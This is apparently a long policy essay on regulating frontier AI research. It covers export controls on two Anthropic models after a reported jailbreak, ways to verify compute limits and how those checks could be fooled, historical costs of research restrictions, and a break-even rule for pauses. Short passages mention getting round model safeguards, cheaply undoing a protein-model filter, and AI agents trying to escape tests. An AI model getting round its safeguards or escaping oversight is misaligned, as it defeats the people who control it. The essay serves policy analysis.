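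Governments can also intervene only when someone tries to turn a design into a substance. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and thezvi reported in *AI #196* in November 2026 that the United States now had a national policy on such screening. This screening doesn't restrict AI research, but it doesn't address cyberattacks, which don't require a laboratory.

### Publication and release

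A rule on release lets scientists study what they like but limits who gets the result. In June 2026 the US government used export controls this way against two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models, so the company switched both off for every customer. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

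Anthropic disputed the danger. According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*, the company said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It also said that other public models could find the same flaws and that people who defend computer systems used this ability every day. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a regulator still has to ask how much a release adds to what people can already do.

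On 26 June the government agreed to let certain American organisations use Mythos again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Officials could reverse their decision within three weeks because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled.

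Existing export law is poorly suited to open-weight models. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate controls on dual-use goods, excludes software that is "generally available to the public". A developer might therefore avoid the controls by releasing a model to everyone, even though such a release can't be undone.

Scientists can hold back part of their work instead of all of it. Maiwald and colleagues considered their finding a possible hazard because it shows that people can cheaply undo a common safeguard. They published it so that others would build better safeguards, but kept back the models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code. The paper still describes the method in detail, so withholding these materials mostly makes misuse more work. It also makes the result harder for other scientists to check.

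### Can defensive research be exempt?

Maiwald's team could test the filter only by restoring the ability it was meant to remove. A ban on training models with viral data would have stopped the study, and developers might have kept trusting a safeguard that costs $80 to undo. The same problem arises whenever researchers attack a chatbot to find its weaknesses or let an AI agent try to break out of a test.

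An exemption for research whose purpose is safety would be open to abuse, because anyone can claim that purpose, as governments have done with secret biodefence programmes. Even honest safety research can make AI more powerful. Companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, to teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. A safety exemption would have covered that work from the start, although the same method also taught chatbots to follow instructions well, which helped make them so useful.

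Rules about how scientists work are easier to enforce than rules about what they intend. A regulator can check whether a laboratory has vetted its staff, kept an experimental model off the internet and let an outsider review results before releasing them. An attacker could meet all of these conditions, but would find it much harder to take anything out of the laboratory. A harmless project might also have to meet them if it used a dangerous model or dangerous data.

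Developers could also give different people different versions of a model. Fable 5 already passes sensitive questions about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. Some researchers are trying to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before general release and keep the full version for approved scientists. By contrast, a filter like the ones on Evo 2 and ESM3-open removes the ability for everyone, including virologists.

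But someone has to decide whom to approve. The June order based approval on nationality, so it excluded a British hospital's security team as well as foreign criminals. An international body could instead accredit laboratories based on their precautions, so that a virologist in Nairobi could qualify on the same terms as one in Boston. Researchers would still need an institution that could afford the precautions, and a student with a good idea but no laboratory would have to find one that would take them on.

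## Can compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

A rival government will trust a licence or a limit on training only if somebody can check that developers comply. But an inspector with enough access to check a model may also be able to copy it, because its weights are just a file. The fear that inspectors would steal business secrets helped defeat the inspection protocol for biological weapons.

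### What an inspector has to establish

Suppose a company reports that it trained a model on 30,000 chips for three months, stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP and passed a test for help with biological weapons. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's job into four checks:

1. The company did the work it declared, and the model it shows is the one that work produced.
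2. The model, its data and its code meet the rule, for example by passing the test.
3. The company's known data centres did no other large job on the side.
4. Nobody has a large stock of chips hidden elsewhere.

Anyone who wants to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest, so perfect records from a declared data centre are of little use if the company can hide another one.

### What carries over from the IAEA

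In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme, for both model development and computing power. She asked how hard each would be to build, whether it needed several governments, who would want it, and whether it could start within a year. Her article works through three of them.

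She rates a database of published information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags them by country and likely relevance, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission. She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. Companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests, but they decide what to include and can stop at any time. She gives itemised hardware inventories a low rating because no international body can make companies submit them.

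These ratings reflect how easy each tool would be to start using, and a ranking by how much each would catch might look very different. A public database would include a secretly trained model only if someone leaked its existence or the company carelessly left a trace. A full inventory would be much harder to cheat. It may also be more feasible than Krawec suggests, since a government can demand one without an international authority. The United States already requires some foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year in return for easier access to chips, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

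### Counting chips

Inspectors can compare an inventory with the previous one, using the same sum as in nuclear accounting:

**missing = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing count**

Say a company starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and records 5,000 as sold or scrapped. It should have 115,000, but the inspectors count 113,000:

100,000 + 20,000 − 5,000 − 113,000 = 2,000

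Inspectors can count chips exactly, unlike nuclear powders, because each chip has a serial number. If the count falls short of the records, either the records are wrong or the chips are gone. Some may have broken without anyone recording it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, breakages would explain about 500 of the 2,000 missing chips.

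If all 2,000 are running somewhere else, and each performs an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) they can do:

2,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about one-fourteenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which Belfield would require a licence. MIRI's staff assume chips about two and a half times as fast, which would cut the margin to less than sixfold. An inspector who enforced only Belfield's threshold could accept the gap for now.

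The margin shrinks if governments have to lower the threshold as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, the missing chips could train one in 100 days after about two and a half years, or after 14 months if it falls tenfold a year. The missing chips could already exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. At that ceiling, 290 missing chips would be enough for a forbidden run in 100 days, fewer than the company would expect to break in a year. A lower threshold therefore requires a much more accurate count.

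Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the newest abilities while governments prepare defences against them.

### Where the chips are

Inspectors can count only the chips they know about. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has located hold only about 15 per cent of the total. The paper estimates that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for even after a more thorough search. New chips would be easier to register because few factories make them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide registry, but none exists. American export records show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, but not how many it still has.

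The most established way to check is to visit a data centre and read serial numbers, but inspectors can be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the group put out dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to see. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines work. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and have it identify itself with a secret key stored inside it.

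Another proposal is to pick chips at random by serial number and give their owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to the nearest American embassy. An owner who had smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time, and no inspector would need to enter the data centre. Nobody uses this method for chips yet.

Another method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a server at a known location. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Engineers have built a rough prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. The servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is very little for a chip manufacturer. But the method doesn't work on chips in a warehouse, and a smuggler might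 fool it by using a faster connection or taking over one of the servers.

American law may soon require such a check. In March 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 0 for a version of the Chip Security Act that would let the government accept "periodic" audits instead of location tracking, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that visits have to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. The chip industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company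 could track its chips.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress still had to pass. The bill covers chips sent abroad, so other countries would learn nothing from it about American data centres. A treaty would need a system that covered both sides and that neither ran alone.

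### Finding a hidden data centre

Satellites can look for data centres without anyone's permission. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a detection program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips has much the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records have similar limits, because a small data centre uses no more power than many other businesses.

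The 2,000 missing chips would draw about 2 megawatts, so satellites would probably not find them. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips would need nearly ten months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, while 1,000 would pass MIRI's ceiling in a month. Satellites are therefore useful for enforcing Belfield's threshold but much less so for MIRI's. Even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go undetected if their owners hid them.

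### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still have to determine what it computes. Much of the work on this builds on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which studied how to verify limits on large training runs by monitoring computing power. One method Shavit discussed is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model during training. An inspector randomly picks a stretch between two copies, reruns it with the declared data and code, and checks that the result is close to the later copy. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run.

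The method is still at the research stage because a developer might forge copies that pass. Researchers have devised tests to catch forgeries, but Baker and colleagues still list forgery as an unsolved problem. Even a genuine record shows only that the declared work took place, and the chips could have done other work as well.

To detect undeclared work, inspectors could fit meters to the chips. If a declared job took 90 days when it should have taken 60, or the chips used more power than the job needed, the chips were probably doing something else as well. Meters could be added to existing chips, but they are imprecise, and a small job could go undetected within the margin of error. Devices that read the data passing between chips would show much more, but the best versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. Both methods are still proposals, and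 a thorough system might need millions of devices.

Chips could also keep their own records. Some already have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. That software could make a chip sign a record of each job, showing which code and data produced which model. Developers have published a limited version of such a tool. But Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough to stop a government that controls the building from tampering with them. A graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component in 2020, and Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in the hardware, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

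Some proposals go further and would have chips block forbidden work. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's Executive Council disable chips remotely. Baker and colleagues, like Gomes, would require several parties to approve such a step.

### Asking the people who work there

Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology. Building a frontier model also takes many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. An international body could let employees see parts of what their company had declared, so they could recognise a lie. Regular private meetings with every employee would make it harder for the company to tell who had spoken up.

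Paying whistleblowers may also help. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reported that in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill, which then went to the House, to give people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. But reporting one's own government to a foreign inspector is far more dangerous than helping the American government, and a state could give secret work to a few carefully chosen people. As AI takes over more of the programming, fewer people will need to know about such work. Whistleblowers would still make other kinds of cheating riskier, such as tampering with chips or building a hidden data centre, because these also require staff.

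### What the inspectors would learn

Each method exposes something different, and the most informative ones put the most valuable secrets at risk:

| Method | Readiness in December 2026 | What it could expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Partial records for American exports; no worldwide registry | Who owns the chips and where they are |
| Visits to data centres | In use for exports | Equipment and layout, perhaps customers' names |
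| Location by signal delay | Prototype | Location |
| Satellite images | In use | The size and position of the site |
| Power meters on chips | Proposed | How busy the chips are and roughly what kind of work they do |
| Reading data between chips | Proposed | Customers' data, algorithms and possibly weights |
| Repeating part of the training | Research | Weights, training data and algorithms |
| Records signed by the chip | Limited versions; not secure against a state | Code and data, unless the chip releases only a result |
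| Whistleblowers and interviews | In use in other fields | Anything the staff know |

The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, accepting the risk that this would help the other side attack them. Model weights and algorithms are harder to share than locations because a rival could use them immediately.

Baker and colleagues propose to solve this with a small group of computers in a room that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and secure the machines, so they could trust the result. The company would control the doors and cables to keep its model inside. It would bring in the weights, code and data, the computers would run the agreed tests, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" would leave the room. No such facility exists for a treaty. Some chips offer an electronic version called Confidential Computing, which is meant to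 let several parties feed encrypted data into one approved program without seeing each other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, though Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break into current versions.

A company that sees the tests in advance can train its model to pass them, but one that can't see them has to worry that a test is really a way to copy its model. Allowing only a one-word result to leave the testing room removes most of that danger, because a model's weights can't fit into one word. But an inspector can't learn what went wrong from the word "fail", and each follow-up question reveals a little more about the model. The company and the inspectors could agree beforehand on how much information may leave, and allow more only if there were signs of a violation.

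The same room could protect customers' privacy. To check a rule on how people use a model, inspectors may need records of what users typed, which could include medical questions or company plans. A program in the room could search the records and report only whether it found a forbidden use. A cloud company, which rents out computing power, would have to reveal less. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much it rents to each customer, which would show who the large customers were but not what they computed.

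Inspection equipment could also leak secrets, for example if somebody hid a transmitter in a power meter. To prevent this, both sides would have to agree on a simple public design, watch the manufacturing and take random samples apart. Companies might trust a UN inspectorate more than officials from a rival country, but the inspectorate would have no spies or surveillance network of its own. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and an AI body would probably depend on them too.

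### Work too small to see

Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checking smaller projects would require monitoring ordinary computers and using much more precise methods. They see some advantage in leaving smaller projects out, because it gives governments less room to overreach.

But small projects can be dangerous too. The retraining that restored the abilities of Maiwald's filtered protein models would have taken a single chip about 17 hours at the speed assumed above. No satellite could detect that, and a power meter in a large data centre could easily miss it. Even with a large declared run, inspectors might only be able to show that 90 per cent of the training data followed a rule, and a developer could put a small set of forbidden virus data in the rest.

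Research on algorithms is the hardest to check. The important part of the doctoral student's cheaper training method, which MIRI's treaty might forbid, may be a page of mathematics. Gomes points out that people can already run and modify smaller models on consumer hardware, so the student might not need a data centre. MIRI's ban would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies, which work best when hundreds of people share a secret, but only the student and her supervisor might know this one. She could tell anyone about the method before inspectors found it in the code of a large training run.

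## What restrictions on research have cost in the past

Licences, inspections and bans would all slow some AI research, but nobody can measure by how much before the rules exist. The best evidence comes from other fields, where governments restricted research and economists later counted the papers, patents or products. Research speeds up and slows down for many reasons, so a good study also tracks a comparison group of similar work that the rule did not cover and measures how much the two diverge.

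### More expensive research on dangerous germs

In 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the American mail, and five people died. Congress responded by tightening the rules on "select agents", which are germs and toxins officially listed as dangerous. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain people from handling them, including anyone convicted of a serious crime and most citizens of countries the United States regarded as sponsors of terrorism. A second law, in June 2002, required every laboratory that held a select agent to register, accept inspections and submit its staff to security checks.

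Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws. Their comparison group was research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list. After the laws, scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola each year and more organisations took part, although the researchers had expected the work to be concentrated in a few well-guarded institutions.

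But each million dollars of American research money produced far fewer papers. CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010), from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the averages in the first two columns of figures, and the other two follow from them:

| Germ | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise compared with *Klebsiella* |
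| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | – |

Dias and colleagues estimate that the cost per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold, which is close to the raw figures. But *Klebsiella* papers also became about 50% more expensive, even though no new law applied to them. Adjusting for that leaves an increase of 1.5-fold for Ebola and 3.7-fold for anthrax.

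Even these lower figures probably overstate the cost of the rules. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, points out that the study did not account for the kind of research funded, or for the price of laboratory animals and of experiments in high-security laboratories. The government also spent much more on the subject after the attacks, and a new laboratory may take years to produce its first paper. Morse had some reason to defend the rules, since he had worked for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and helped to design the first select-agent rules in the 1990s, but his objections are sound.

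Some of the burden was real. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of researchers said they had spent research money on compulsory security upgrades, and over 20 per cent said the rules affected their work with other scientists. Many newcomers to the field soon left, which did not happen among people who studied *Klebsiella*.

The benefit to the public is harder to determine. According to Morse, laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, and one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. There are no earlier figures to compare these with, because before 2002 a laboratory that neither sent nor received these germs did not have to register. People with some training can also collect several of the germs from nature.

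This is the closest precedent for accrediting AI laboratories or controlling access to dangerous biological data. It suggests that a field can keep growing under such rules if somebody pays for compliance, as Congress did. A university AI group that had to comply on its existing budget would have to do less research.

### How American stem-cell researchers found a way round

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which come from early embryos and can grow into any tissue in the body. Federal grants could pay for work on cell lines that already existed, but not for making or studying new ones. Scientists could still do both with private or state money if they kept that work physically separate from federally funded research. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, so few were of much use for developing treatments.

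*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counts how often American and foreign scientists cited 16 important stem-cell papers from before the policy. It does the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the government put no special limits on RNA interference. If American research fell relative to foreign research in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was probably the cause.

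The study found that American follow-on research fell sharply and then recovered. It was about 59 per cent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 alone, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

The best-known universities recovered by raising private money. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had collected about $50 million from donors by 2006. Over the whole period, output fell by about a third at the top 25 American universities and by 46 per cent at other American institutions, which never fully caught up. Working with foreign colleagues also helped. Papers that Americans wrote with them declined only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone declined most.

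The study has weaknesses, several of which Furman and colleagues discuss. American output had already fallen by about half in 2001, although Bush did not announce the policy until August and a project usually takes at least six months to reach print. Uncertainty after the 2000 election, when officials stopped processing grant applications, may explain part of the damage. The results also depend on the comparison group. When Furman and colleagues compared embryonic work with other stem-cell research, only the drop in 2002 and 2003 stood out. They distrust that comparison because scientists who could not get money for embryonic cells may have moved to other kinds. And since the study measures American research against foreign research, it cannot show how much the world lost overall.

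A similar condition on public grants would barely affect OpenAI or Anthropic, which pay for their own research. It would affect universities, and the smaller ones would probably suffer most again. MIRI's treaty also resembles the stem-cell policy in that scientists could keep using existing models, which would grow steadily more out of date, as did the old cell lines they were allowed to keep using.

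American stem-cell researchers recovered with private money and foreign partners, but a binding international rule would apply to both. If every leading country enforced it, an American scientist could not continue the work with a colleague in Singapore. The losses of 2002 and 2003 may therefore be a better guide to the effect of a global limit than the recovery that followed.

### Inventions and apps that never appeared

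Some restrictions apply to results instead of money or materials. From July 1940 the US patent office could order inventors to keep an invention secret for as long as the government thought necessary. Inventors had no right to appeal, and from 1941 anyone who disobeyed could go to prison for up to two years. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders during the Second World War, about one for every 25 patent applications, on subjects ranging from radar to synthetic materials. It cancelled nearly all of them at the end of November 1945.

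Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that companies that had received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other technologies. The effect lasted until at least 1960, fifteen years after the orders ended. Some companies stopped patenting for a while. The effect was strongest for companies outside the government's wartime research programme and weaker for large companies.

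Later inventors were also less likely to cite the affected companies' patents if those patents had stayed secret for a long time. Gross attributes this to a missing generation of follow-on inventions. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that in an earlier version of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940, which the orders could have kept secret for up to five years longer.

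Gross also tested whether the restriction achieved its purpose. He took new technical terms from the titles of secret patents and looked for them in other patents and publications. They seldom appeared until after the war, so the orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view. The studies of anthrax and stem cells measured only research output, which can make a restriction look like pure waste even if it prevented the harm it was meant to prevent.

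Patents are an imperfect measure of research, because a company that feared a secrecy order could keep inventing but stop applying for patents. The war also disrupted much else at the same time, and Gross left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret for much longer. Still, the wartime secrecy orders are the best precedent for a ban on sharing AI methods. The doctoral student who found a cheaper way to train language models would be in much the same position as an inventor in 1942. AI researchers often post papers and code online as soon as they finish them, so her method would probably have spread faster than a wartime patent. Silencing her might therefore prevent more follow-on work, though it would also be much harder to do.

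Evidence from consumer software is less relevant but often comes up in arguments about regulation. Since May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required app developers to ask permission before they use personal data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let people see, correct and delete it. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It concluded that the law made about a third of the available apps disappear and halved the rate at which new ones arrived. It also estimated, using a model of the market, that the long-run benefit to consumers fell by about a third.

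Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and had probably overestimated how many apps left because of the law. Google also removes apps for other reasons, so the timing is weak evidence that the law caused the exits. The estimate of lost benefit depends on how good the missing apps would have been, which nobody can observe. Users did gain less intrusive European apps, according to *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from NBER, the American economics institute that issued the study.

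The GDPR regulates products and data, so these figures are not direct evidence about laboratory research. If the law caused even part of the fall in new apps, other rules that apply to small developers as well as large ones could have a similar effect. A compute threshold avoids most of that problem as long as small developers stay below it.

### A moratorium that seems to have cost little

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that they might create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. No law required anyone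 to stop, but scientists seem to have respected the request.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment was. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier ones required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and an advisory committee made up largely of scientists.

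Experiments then showed less danger than people had feared. In 1979, for example, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus rarely infected mice. NIH had begun to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

Lasting damage from the 1970s restrictions on recombinant DNA research is hard to find. Genentech, a new Californian company, made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. But this is an impression from the field's history, with no comparison group like those in the studies of anthrax and stem cells. Some scientists certainly lost time. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about half a year from the summer of 1976. In 1978, a Harvard team led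 by Walter Gilbert had to travel to Porton Down, a British military research centre, for a maximum-security laboratory where it could work on the human insulin gene. The samples were contaminated, and the team ended up with the rat gene instead. Genentech had avoided the strictest rules by building its insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying human DNA.

### Why it was cheaper

The recombinant DNA rules differed from the others in several ways that a government could copy:

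| Restriction | Duration | Stricter for riskier work? | Who decided | How it could be relaxed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | Seven-month moratorium, then guidelines | Yes | Scientists, then NIH with their advice | NIH revised the guidelines as results came in |
| Select agents | Still in force | Only after a presidential order in 2010 | Government departments | A review of the list at least every two years |
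| Embryonic stem cells | August 2001 to March 2009 | No | The president | A new president |
| Secret patents | 1940 to 1945 in most cases | No | The patent office and four government bodies | Agreement of all four bodies, until the mass cancellation |

The complete stop in 1974 was short and covered only some experiments. Afterwards, biologists could usually get permission by taking more care, but stem-cell researchers could not, because the decision depended on when the cells had been created. Select-agent researchers also waited a long time for graded rules. Until the changes that followed the 2010 order, laboratories had to apply the same controls to every listed agent, however dangerous. Officials then selected 13 agents for extra security.

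Scientists understood the recombinant DNA experiments well enough to tell which ones needed a sealed laboratory, although people who review their own field also have a motive to be lenient. NIH could relax the rules without waiting for an election or a peace treaty. Wartime patent secrecy orders were easier to impose than to lift, because one of the four bodies could impose an order but all four had to agree to lift it. An official at the time described a "natural tendency" to be cautious. MIRI's treaty avoids this problem for emergency changes to its limits, since they would lapse unless approved, but it would let either American or Chinese inspectors block a medium-sized training run.

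One case in which restrictions did little harm to research is not enough to establish which of these features mattered most, and luck helped too, because the danger turned out to be small. If the mice had fallen ill, NIH would have had to keep the strict rules, which would have held back more research but also done more good. In 1974 few laboratories could do the experiments, and hardly any company had money at stake. AI developers have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake and far more competitors.

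AI also has no safety test as simple as injecting mice. A laboratory can show that a model did not try to escape during an evaluation, but not that it never will. Restrictions meant to be relaxed as evidence of safety arrives might stay in place for a long time because nobody can produce evidence that would satisfy a cautious reviewer.

### Two AI models switched off for 18 days

There are few good measurements of how restrictions affect AI research. In 2023, Italy's data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect on programmers by comparing more than 36,000 users of the coding platform GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Experienced Italian programmers got less done on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more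 and better code. The study covers using a chatbot, not studying or building one, and many people now rely on AI far more heavily.

The export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026 affected many more people. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says they were the first that the United States is known to have used against a particular frontier model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5.21 pm on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check its users.

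The controls lasted 18 days, although more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos in the final week (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). All of Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed available throughout.

No one has published a measure of the research lost. Most users probably lost little, since they could use a slightly weaker model and the suspension lasted only 18 days. Some scientists may have lost more. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* says that Mythos users included selected biologists and people who defend computer systems. Their version had some safeguards removed, so an ordinary chatbot might have refused their questions. Anthropic's foreign employees also couldn't use the company's best models in their work.

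A longer-lasting harm is that researchers and companies may hesitate to depend on a model that a government can withdraw within hours. Anthropic made a much stronger claim, that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. Anthropic was the company under restriction, and the government lifted the order before anyone could test its prediction.

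The order was so broad because it gave Anthropic no time and relied on a distinction that the company could not make. An international body could avoid both problems fairly easily by giving notice, except in an emergency, and by basing access on accreditation instead of nationality. It would also need to give reasons, since a company cannot fix a fault it has not been told about.

### Pauses that companies chose

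OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own work in 2026. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, Axios reported in August. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a much wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. The company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, Reuters reported.

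Neither company seems to have published what this cost. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after its largest run could go ahead, which shows only that the pause did not stop a model that was nearly ready. To estimate the cost, an outsider would need to know how many chips stood idle, what the staff did instead and which results came late. If a two-week pause idled 100,000 chips that could each earn $2 an hour, the lost computing time would be worth about $67 million. The loss could be close to zero if the company used the chips to serve customers or run other experiments.

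Some of the paused work was meant to make AI safer. When Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations, it reduced the risk of another break-in but also delayed any findings from them. A regulator that ordered a pause would have to decide whether such tests could continue, and under what precautions.

These pauses probably held back research less than compulsory ones would, because each company could choose which runs to stop and restart them once it was satisfied. Under an international order, a company would have to wait for others to agree, as inventors did in 1945.

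## How much delay is worth how much safety?

A two-week pause at one company may do very little harm. A treaty that held back frontier research for years would do far more, and its supporters would have to show that the extra safety was worth it.

### A break-even rule

A delay pays if the fall in the probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by what the catastrophe would destroy, is greater than the benefits people forgo by waiting:

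**fall in probability × loss > benefits forgone**

The figures that follow are stipulated to show how the rule works. Suppose a year's delay forgoes 1 per cent of everything at stake, as it would if AI promised a hundred equally good years and people lost one of them. If the catastrophe would destroy everything, the delay has to cut its probability by more than one percentage point, for example from 10 per cent to below 9. Safety programmes may also achieve less than they promise. If this one achieves only half, the promise has to exceed two points. A smaller catastrophe raises the bar:

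| What the catastrophe would destroy | Cut needed | Promise needed if only half of it is achieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 1 point | 2 points |
| Half of the value at stake | 2 points | 4 points |
| A tenth of it | 10 points | 20 points |

The rule slightly overstates the loss from delay, because people would have enjoyed the forgone benefits only if no catastrophe happened. The difference is small when the starting risk is 10 per cent, but at 50 per cent it lowers the required cut in risk to about half a percentage point.

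Governments also have to judge each further year of delay separately. Suppose the first year of safety work cuts the risk by 3 points, the second by 1.5 and the third by 0.75. If each year of delay means a loss of 1 per cent, the third year loses more than it gains, even though the average cut over the three years is 1.75 points.

The arithmetic is easy, and most of the disagreement is about which numbers belong in it. Three models show which assumptions matter most.

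### Adopting a technology while learning its dangers

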